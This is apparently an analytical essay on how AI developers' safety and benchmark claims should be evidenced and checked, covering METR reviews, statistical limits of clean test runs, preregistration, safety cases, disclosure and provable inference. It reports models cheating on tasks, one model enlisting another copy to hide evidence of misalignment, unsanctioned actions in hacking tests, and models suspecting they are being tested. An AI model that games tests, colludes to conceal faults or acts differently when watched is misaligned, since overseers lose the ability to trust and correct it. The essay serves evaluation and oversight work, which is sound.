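| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to nearly six years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

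It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for a guess, but extrapolating from a trend would miss a model that departs from it.

Anthropic's models present a similar difficulty, without the cheating. Also in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR saw it misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task, and judged that it was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 is one of the two main models in the August risk report, so METR's agreement that the risk is "low" depends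 on a limit to the model's abilities that METR's tests could not find.

METR found Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring because the cheating was fairly overt, and because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company and OpenAI had shared them. METR reasoned that if the company could detect these faults, it would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR also credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

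This inference is sound for faults that a model makes little effort to hide, but it does not extend easily to hidden ones. In one of the incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in visible misconduct could then mean either that models behave better or that they hide their misconduct better, and METR considers it impossible to tell which in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

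### A rating that depends on weakness

A low risk rating that is correct but poorly supported does no harm as long as the reason it is correct stays true. If the risk is low because a model has limited capabilities, that reason may not last, since developers are working to make models more capable.

Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance that a model has dangerous aims is below 10%, and that a model with such aims would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then below 0.1%. If a successor with dangerous aims would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the evidence about its aims is no better, the limit rises to 3%, even if every alignment test gives the same result as before. Better evidence about the first model's aims would still be partly informative about the successor if the two were trained similarly.

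The change could also come quickly. METR thought it plausible that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress by July. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review three months after the date the August report covers, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. A reviewer who agrees that risk was low in July because the models were limited has said little about the risk from the models on sale in October.

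METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion three times, but its confidence in the supporting evidence fell each time. Someone reading only the ratings could mistake the repeated endorsements for a growing record of success for the company's methods. A year without a catastrophe would also be little evidence that those methods work, because weak models would not have caused one even if the methods had missed serious misalignment.

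In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. If a rating depends on a model's limited capability, this would mean naming the tasks the model must be unable to do, and withdrawing the rating if the model can do them or if nobody can measure whether it can.

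## How strong must the evidence behind a claim be?

Any test covers only a few of the tasks a model could face, so part of every result is luck. Statistical methods can estimate how large that part is, but they can't show whether the tester chose relevant tasks, graded the answers properly or tested the version customers get.

### How much can luck explain?

The *standard error* of a score measures how far the score is likely to stray from its true value because of the particular questions asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. If a model passes a proportion p of n questions:

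standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The standard error of the gap between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, and Epoch reported 10%. If each test had used 290 problems, the scores would be 4.8 standard errors apart. But OpenAI may have used only 180, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In that case, the standard error is 3.2 points for OpenAI's score, 1.8 points for Epoch's and 3.7 points for the gap between them, which makes the gap 4.1 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 20,000 pairs of tests, so a difference in the tests or the models must explain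 it.

Small gaps take far more questions to establish. Comparing two models question by question helps, because some questions are hard for both. Even then, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, although Miller's stated assumptions seem to give about 730. Both figures ignore randomness in the models' answers. If each model gives one pass-or-fail answer per question, and the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, the same formula gives more than 3,600 questions.

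The simple formula also fails on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. For pass-or-fail results they recommend the *Wilson interval*, as does *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). With z = 1.96, its limits are:

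(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The true rate could be as low as 11% or as high as 35% (Wilson interval).

### What can a clean record prove?

If all 43 runs had been clean, the simple formula would have given a standard error of zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never misbehaves. A better calculation starts from the chance of n clean runs in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a true failure rate of p. The highest rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is:

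upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 43 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 6.7%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the method for calculating this limit to a 1934 paper. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that getting the limit below one in a thousand takes about 2,995 clean runs. A tester needs about the same number of runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure at least once.

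AISI saw no unsanctioned actions in its 44 runs with five other models. If it divided those runs about equally, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%. AISI's result is therefore weak evidence that any one of the five avoids unsanctioned actions.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures when a model is used heavily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a rate of one in a thousand, 10 million conversations would produce 10,000 failures.

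A clean test record is strong evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses, that a model's harm rate is p or that it is half of p. Each clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2). If p is 1%, 520 clean runs, one for each prompt in a widely used public test set, reduce those odds to about a fourteenth of their starting value. If p is 0.1%, the same runs reduce them only to 77% of that value.

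For the rarest harms, larger benchmarks don't solve the problem. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur argues that testers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. Nobody knows which dangerous uses are that rare, but Kaur is right about any that are.

### When 3,000 runs count for less

These formulas assume that the runs are independent and that the tasks represent the model's actual use. Neither assumption is safe.

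DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on real results, so the test carried about as much information as 1,000 unrelated questions. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error for o3 were twice the calculated one, the gap between OpenAI and Epoch would shrink from 4.1 standard errors to about two. Luck would still be an unlikely explanation for the gap, but a much more plausible one than before.

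AISI's runs were related in another way, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. If the 43 runs carried only as much information as 15 independent ones, an observed rate of about 20% would have an interval from 7% to 45%. The published counts aren't enough to calculate the right adjustment, so the interval of 11% to 35%, which assumes independent runs, is best treated as the narrowest the data could justify.

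Evaluation awareness can weaken the evidence more. The early version of Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of cases. At that rate, a tester would need 75,000 runs to get 3,000 in which the model didn't suspect a test. Kaur describes a worse case, in which a model that detects a test adopts a single strategy for all of it. Every run then reflects the same choice, and the tester learns very little from adding more.

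A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines bad results less than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of a fault even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems safer than discounting such results, because Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated while it was attacking real people.

No formula can correct for unrepresentative tasks. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions is a different quantity from its accuracy on the work customers give it, and a standard error for either one doesn't measure the difference between them. In its 2026 guidance on statistical models, the US standards agency criticized common practice for confusing different measures of performance, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

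### Graders, controls and baselines

More runs can also make a wrong result more precise, and a confidence interval won't reveal faults in the problems or the grader. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch had fixed smaller faults before. In January, it found that its grader for one of the hardest problems was faulty and that five versions or settings of OpenAI's models had in fact solved the problem.

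When an AI grades the answers, someone has to check a sample of the grades by hand, including passes. If the grader misses half of a model's failures, 3,000 runs that it marks clean only rule out failure rates above 0.2%, instead of above 0.1%. False alarms distort estimates of rare failures even more. If a model fails in 1% of answers and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, most of the flagged answers will be fine.

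Tests for a missing capability need a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. If the testers' method can't bring out the capability in that model, its failure to do so in a new model is weak evidence that the capability is missing. Kaur's calculation shows how much a good method helps. Suppose a method gets harmful output in 90% of attempts on unsafe models but 10% on acceptable ones. A single failed attempt then cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. For a harm with a one-in-a-thousand rate, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same. A method that succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of model provides no evidence. These figures are illustrative, and testers would have to measure the real ones. They would also have to document the prompts, tools, attempts and time they used, so that others could tell whether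 the control and the new model had received the same effort.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model answers 60% of questions about laboratory work correctly, that is far more worrying when experts score 40% than when they score 95%. An earlier model can also serve as a baseline if both take the same test. *A Calibrated Instrument* adds a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model. If the method finds a difference between them, its other findings are suspect. The same technique could help check last-minute changes to a model. A developer could set an acceptable margin in advance, say 3 points, and rerun a shorter test on the released checkpoint to show that its score had stayed within that margin.

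### Fixing the plan before the test

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan for a test, including the tasks, scoring rule and analysis, before running it. It stops testers from choosing a threshold after seeing the score. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that preregistration lets reviewers tell a prediction from an explanation invented afterwards, and recommends it for AI research, where publishing venues do not require it.

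*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives an unusually strict example. (*P-hacking* is trying many analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their final protocol and rules for which future models would qualify. They then ran the protocol on six models released later, so they could not have tuned it to suit those models. The first of the six, Grok 4.20, was the main test.

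Developers could similarly register a test plan before they finish the model. The plan should name the result that would defeat the claim. For a claimed failure rate below one in a thousand, it might specify 2,995 runs and commit the company to not making the claim if even one run fails. A plan would also have helped with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, because the company would have had to decide whom to follow up with before it knew who had given the alarming answers.

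The plan also needs a rule for when to stop testing. A tester who recalculates the usual 95% confidence interval after every run, and stops as soon as it looks good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that accounts for repeated checking. Testing stops once an upper bound on the chance of a previously unseen kind of failure drops below a threshold set beforehand. The bound holds only for inputs like those in the test.

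Preregistration does not fix a badly designed test. A developer could also run the test privately, see that it passes, and then register the plan. A public registration date can't rule this out, but outsiders can reduce the risk by supplying new tasks after registration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried, so a developer that cheats would at least have to lie about it.

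### Safety cases

No single test can establish that a model's overall risk is low. Other industries use *safety cases*, which the UK nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), quoting an established standard, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each, and explains why together they support the broad claim. Its owners are supposed to keep it up to date throughout the system's life.

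Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and its August 2026 risk report have much the same structure. According to METR, the 2025 report also argued that its conclusion covered future models within a specified scope. This is a sensible way to avoid writing a new case for every release, provided the scope is strict enough to exclude a model with much stronger abilities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that traditional safety cases assume stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack.

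The structure is valuable because it lets reviewers see which step to challenge. METR could reject much of Anthropic's evidence against misalignment and still accept the rating because it could see that the rating depended mostly on the limits on capability.

Combining test results can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, any one of which would stop an attack, and each passes 1,000 tests without a failure. Each has a failure rate below about 0.3%. Multiplying the three limits suggests that at most about 3 attacks in 100 million would get through. This is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and an attack that gets past one may well get past the others. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound that doesn't assume independence. Here the bound is 0.1%, the same as for 3,000 tests of the whole system without a failure.

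### Matching the evidence to the claim

It would be wasteful to demand a safety case for a mathematics score, and a mathematics score would be poor evidence of safety. The standards below seem reasonable for the four main kinds of claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | Released checkpoint, stated harness, checked grader, confidence interval | A matched rerun with a gap too large for luck |
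| A failure rate | All of the above, plus realistic tasks and an upper limit below the advertised rate | A lower limit above the advertised rate on comparable tasks |
| The absence of a capability | Documented elicitation, a positive control, a human or earlier-model baseline, a threshold set beforehand | A reproducible success, or a score over the threshold |
| Low overall risk | A safety case with outside review, naming the evidence it depends on | The failure of any step the argument can't do without |

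Under the second row, a measured rate below 1% is not always enough to support a claim of "under 1%". If a model fabricates sources in 9 of 1,000 answers, its measured rate is 0.9%, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 1.7%. At the same measured rate, the developer would need about 38,000 answers to bring the upper limit down to 1%. With the 1,000 answers it has, it could claim "under 2%".

Official guidance is least helpful for the last two rows. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated tests, does not cover interpreting results or testing safeguards. Most of the special problems of testing agents are also left to other documents.

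### Would strict standards slow releases or reward easy tests?

Developers can fairly object that such tests take time. The runs in which Claude models entered real systems lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, according to Anthropic. With 100 runs going at once, 3,000 runs of that length would take between 12 days and six weeks. Meanwhile, customers would go without an improved model, which might also be safer than the old one.

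But the standard for claims need not apply to releases. A company with 43 clean runs could still release its model if it gave up the stronger claim and reported that the failure rate is probably below 7%. For the release decision, Kaur bases the required evidence on how the harm from releasing an unsafe model compares with the harm from delaying a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model would do 1,000 times as much damage as delaying a safe one, the developer should wait until the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 in 1,000. If those odds start at 1 in 10, the tests must reduce them a hundredfold. If the release would do only five times as much damage as the delay, odds of 1 in 10 are already low enough, and the developer needn't test further.

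Anthropic explained that its July account of the hacking incidents relied on a limited analysis because it wanted to disclose them quickly. It could have disclosed them just as quickly without stating a cause.

The objection about easy tests is harder to answer. Testers can write thousands of multiple-choice questions cheaply, but realistic tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a dataset of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. At the same price per contract, 3,000 would cost nearly $12 million. A rule that rewarded narrow intervals would push developers towards cheap questions that reveal little about legal work.

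Reviewers should therefore prefer a wide interval from a relevant test to a narrow one from an irrelevant test. They should also give credit for methods that separate safe models from unsafe ones, since a few good prompts can reveal as much as thousands of poor ones. Both remedies are incomplete, because a developer that chooses its own tasks can still choose easy ones, and judging a task's relevance takes expertise that a formula can't replace.

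### Outside analysts need the same standards

Outside analysts make the same mistakes as developers. Epoch published FrontierMath scores for over a year before correcting 42% of the problems, and AISI gave some agents a faulty prompt. Failures outside the model can lower scores too. Epoch marked 21 of 290 questions wrong because repeated attempts to reach one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. It disclosed this, and also disclosed that xAI had paid it to test Grok 4.

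Readers also need to know what control the developer had over an outside analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto their October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers could not have known this without the disclosure.

An outside finding of failure needs enough data as well. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of no more than 1%, and an analyst finds 3 failures in 100 runs. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would do at least that badly about 8% of the time, so the result justifies a larger test but doesn't refute the claim. Four failures would be stronger evidence, since a model with that rate would fail four or more times in only about 2% of such tests. But if the analyst ran the same test on 20 models with a true rate of 1%, there would be a 31% chance that at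 least one failed four or more times. Reporting only that model's result would be selective, just as it is when a developer publishes only its best score.

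## What data must a developer publish for others to check a claim?

Nobody can recalculate a confidence interval without the results behind it, or rerun a test without knowing how the developer ran it. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material private, but they also leave out a lot that is neither secret nor dangerous.

### What a rerun needs

The list below starts with what reveals least about the model and the test.

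| What the developer shares | Errors it can expose | Reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint identifier | The developer tested one version and released another | Hardly any |
| Prompts and settings | More reasoning effort, longer answers or more attempts than customers get | Prompts may contain the questions, or ways around safeguards |
| Harness code | Software that helps or handicaps the model | The harness may be valuable in itself |
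| Grader | Wrong answer keys, loose definitions, unreliable AI grading | It often contains the answers |
| Result for each item | Miscounting, dropped questions, a score that depends on faulty questions | Hardly any, if the questions stay hidden |
| Transcripts | Cheating, failed connections, signs that the model suspected a test | Hazardous content, private data, the model's reasoning |
| Access to the model | Results that don't recur, or that hold only on the developer's questions | Security, cost, unreleased abilities |

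A version label beside each result would have prevented the argument about which version of o1 OpenAI had tested. Test settings can matter just as much. On May 28, 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, and six days later it corrected a setting in one section from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An outsider who followed the original card would have stopped the model at a million tokens, and might have reported a lower score as a failure to reproduce Anthropic's result.

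Results for each problem are useful when a benchmark turns out to be faulty, as FrontierMath did when Epoch found errors in 42% of its problems. Suppose a model scored 60% on 300 problems, and 126 of them later prove faulty. If the developer published only the total, the model's score on the 174 sound problems could be anywhere from 31% to 100%. With a list of the problems the model passed, anyone could recalculate the score, even if the list gave only problem numbers and the questions stayed secret.

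Transcripts, which record a model's actions, show problems that pass/fail results don't. If a model passes by finding the answer in a hidden file, the grader records a pass, and only the transcript shows how the model got the answer. But transcripts come from the developer, and only someone who can run the model can check whether the result repeats or holds on different questions.

### The settings developers leave blank

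Reuel and colleagues found at least one gap in nearly all the published results they checked, and they recorded what was missing. Their database, Evaluation Cards, contains results from 30 organizations, collected from testing software, public leaderboards and contributors. It over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

The researchers looked for a minimal set of fields to report. Every test needs the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. The maximum length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature for 93.9%. The plan and the limits were missing for every agent test.

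Reuel and colleagues compared developers with outsiders on 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both had reported results. On average, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and developers 0.0%. Both groups had tested the same models on the same benchmarks, so the gap can't come from developers choosing tests that are harder to document. The outsiders' average was also poor, about what it would be if they had given both settings for 30 of the 180 pairings and neither for the other 150.

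I'd read the zero cautiously, because it means only that no setting reached the database. A developer that mentioned the temperature in a footnote to a long PDF could still show up as a blank. Some reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature, and the 180 pairings are fewer than one in 250 of those in the database. Still, most readers won't find settings that software built to collect them can't find.

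A rerun could still fail with all the basic fields filled in, because they leave out the hardware and the random seed, a number that lets a tester repeat the same random choices. Reuel and colleagues also used a longer list of 28 fields, including a benchmark's purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of these (10.7%), and none linked to a preregistered plan.

### EvalCards and STREAM

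*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from Evaluation Cards, reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short form for developers to publish with each model. The developer lists the languages and kinds of input it tested, then gives each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. The form also has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The sample forms that the researchers filled in from existing documents had many gaps. The one for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, listed no metric for 6 of 11 benchmarks, no safety results and no outside assessment.

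STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests only, asks developers to explain how each test relates to a real threat, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people score on the same test, and how the results bear on their conclusion. These details help readers check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which they can't judge from the metric and the prompt alone.

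Reuel and colleagues, whose Evaluation Cards system competes with EvalCards and STREAM, class both as partial reporting frameworks with no format for recording individual runs. A developer could therefore complete either form and still leave outsiders unable to repeat the test. EvalCards would mostly help customers compare models, while STREAM would be more useful to someone reviewing a safety claim. All three systems are voluntary, and the Evaluation Cards team displays the gaps it finds but doesn't grade developers.

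### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Once a benchmark's questions are public, they tend to end up in training data, and later scores may partly reflect memorization. This can happen even when a company believes it has kept the two separate. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that it had trained only on the public training problems of ARC-AGI-1, an early ARC Prize benchmark. It later corrected this to say that it had mixed the public training and test problems together and trained on a new split of the combined set. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test problems with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. The risk of contamination is a good reason to withhold questions, answers and many transcripts, but it doesn't justify withholding a model's version label or temperature setting.

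Hazardous results justify withholding only the dangerous details. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous to publish, but the number of attempts, the score, the human baseline and the threshold are not. Prompts that defeat a safeguard fall in between. A developer could publish them after fixing the weakness, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

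Trade secrets are the hardest case because the evidence itself can be secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's explanation that human researchers were responsible. Anthropic called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The explanation matters because gains made by AI would have suggested that AI was speeding up its own development. Outsiders had to trust the company or the reviewers to whom it had given more detail.

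A company can have an unselfish reason to keep its research methods secret, since publishing them could help every other developer move faster. But secrecy also protects the company's lead, and the company decides how much to publish.

### When the best evidence stays hidden

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees for a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the data included training metrics, the computing power used in each area, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

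Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to remove confidential details that might speed up its competitors. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes elsewhere in the assessment account for every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential details.

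Such a table helps readers see which conclusions they can check. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that a competent group looked for bottlenecks, but they can't judge whether it looked for the right ones.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second team might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. The public loses little by relying on one honest reader only when the hidden evidence clearly supports one conclusion.

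Earlier redactions did less damage. The redactions in METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. METR's Lucas Sato listed them and wrote that none affected the conclusions. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR saw both the full and redacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance.

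Withholding the details of the survey of 16 employees in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is harder to defend. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey's questions and the details of the follow-up as non-public evidence. METR found faults in both, such as a lowest answer that covered every probability up to 50%. Publishing the questions would probably not have helped a competitor train a better model, and it would have let anyone spot the problem with that answer.

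### Held-out questions and reading rooms

Outsiders can check a claim in several ways without the developer publishing everything. One is to use *held-out questions*, which an outside group writes and keeps secret. The group runs the model on them and publishes the score. The developer can't train on questions it has never seen. However, if the group uses the developer's commercial service, the questions go to the developer's servers, so the group needs either a promise that the developer won't keep them or new questions for each round.

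Testing models on private questions is the most mature of the methods, and benchmark organizations use it routinely. However, a small set like FrontierMath's 50 held-out problems can detect only large differences. Readers also have to trust whoever keeps the questions, because they can't check the questions' quality themselves. The organization that keeps them can reduce this problem by retiring questions after a year or two and publishing them.

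Transcripts need a different arrangement, similar to a reading room for confidential documents. The developer gives an analyst a complete list of its runs, and the analyst picks which transcripts to read. The analyst reads them on the developer's computers and leaves with counts and short extracts, after the developer checks these for secrets or hazards. If 300 transcripts chosen at random show no sign of a problem, it probably occurs in fewer than 1% of all the runs.

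That calculation fails if the list is incomplete. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents missed the fourth incident because it left out the relevant runs, and a random sample from the same list would have missed it too. Developers already grant this kind of access case by case, but no common standard exists. An analyst's freedom to publish depends on the contract.

### Hashes and secure hardware

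A *hash* can show that a developer has not altered its results since a certain date. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer could use one as follows:

1. As soon as a test ends, it puts the result for each item, the transcripts and the settings in a file, and adds a long random number.
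2. It publishes the file's hash, which reveals nothing about the contents.
3. Later, it gives the file to a reviewer, who computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

Adding a random number to a file before hashing it prevents others from guessing the contents. Without that number, a file containing only a score between 0.0% and 100.0% would have 1,001 possible versions, and anyone could hash each one to find the match. The developer can also hash every transcript separately and then hash the list of those hashes. It can later reveal 50 transcripts and prove that they belonged to the original set, without showing the rest. A hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would identify the exact checkpoint.

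Publishing a file's hash is a decades-old technique that costs almost nothing and is routine in software distribution, but AI developers don't normally use it for test results. A hash shows only that a file has not changed, so it would not expose a result that was false from the start. A developer could also run twelve tests, publish a hash for each, and later release only the file with the best result. If the developer numbered its tests in a public log, others could see that the other eleven existed, but they still couldn't see tests that were never logged.

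Secure hardware can show which software produced a result. Some server chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the software and model it has loaded, then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A tester checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the developer published. If the harness and grader also run in the sealed area, the chip can sign the score too.

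Companies already sell such chips, and they slow a model down far less than cryptographic proofs do. But anyone relying on them has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. Researchers have broken several designs when they had physical access to the machine, and a developer testing its own model has that access. Developers don't usually publish such signatures with their benchmark scores.

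### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof could do part of the same job without a trusted chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't reliably identify a model from its answers, so they may not notice if a service substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker tampers with the text. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. It uses a *zero-knowledge* proof, which lets someone verify a calculation without seeing its secret inputs, in this case the model's weights.

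The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a file that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. When it answers a prompt, it also produces a proof, which the tester's software checks against the commitment. Changing the model, the prompt or the answer should make the check fail. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active at a time:

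- Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, once per model.
- The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end chip.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.
- Overall, the computation costs about 72 times as much per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

A 72-fold overhead rules out proving every answer a popular product gives, but a benchmark has far fewer answers. At these speeds, one chip could prove 1,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each in under three hours, and checking them one after another would take nearly five hours. Proving 100 agent runs of a million tokens each would take one chip about ten and a half days at the same speed, which may not hold for such long texts.

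The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta had announced an LMArena score that a different version earned. If Meta had been required to supply proofs, LMArena could have seen that the entry's commitment did not match the downloadable model.

Even with a proof of each answer, the tester has to grade the answers to check the score, and needs the harness code to know what prompts the model received. The developer could also run the test several times and submit the proofs from its best attempt, unless the tester chooses the questions and allows only one try. Customers would also need proofs, at least for occasional requests, to know that they were getting the model that was tested.

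FlashProve is the least mature of these methods. Its team wrote formal proofs that the protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec the team does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all agree, so someone has to compare them by hand. Nobody has formally checked the prover either, but this matters less to anyone relying on the result, because a correct verifier should reject a false proof whatever software created it.

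### Corrections after publication

Even with all of this in place, developers will publish some wrong numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, contained incorrect figures for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test that gives a model coding tasks it can't complete honestly to see whether it cheats. Anthropic published the right figures on August 5, in an addendum about Claude Opus 4.1, but didn't add a changelog entry recording the fix to the original card until September 2, more than three months after the card came out. For the four weeks in between, the two documents disagreed, and people who read only the original card had no warning that its figures were wrong.

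The changelog still counts in Anthropic's favor. When OpenAI changed figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, Forlini had to compare archived copies to find the changes. A log is most useful when it gives both the old and the new value, as Anthropic's did when it lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6% in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. In the same set of changes, Anthropic reworded a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 so that it covered only "all future frontier models". Anthropic explains in the log that the new wording restores its original commitment. Without that entry, a reader who had saved the first version might reasonably have seen a weaker promise and accused Anthropic of backing out.

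A changelog records the mistakes that a developer accepts. Dhar and colleagues also recommend that developers publish a form for challenging a claim, name the team that must respond, and state how and by when it will judge challenges. Confirmed errors should lead to a correction or a new test. A sensible rule for the Opus 4 card would have been to correct every document that contained the wrong numbers on the day Anthropic published the right ones.

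## Who should replicate claims before release, and with what powers?

Outside reviewers need a developer's evidence to check most safety claims, and they have often received it late. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and the model was already on sale when METR started to review that claim. METR gives dates for the main steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the review began |
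|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Anthropic shares non-public evidence | 0 |
| March 25 | METR sends Anthropic a draft list of disagreements | 19 |
| April 14 | METR sends a draft review | 39 |
| April 27 | METR sends an original and an updated version | 52 |
| May 8 | METR publishes the review | 63 |

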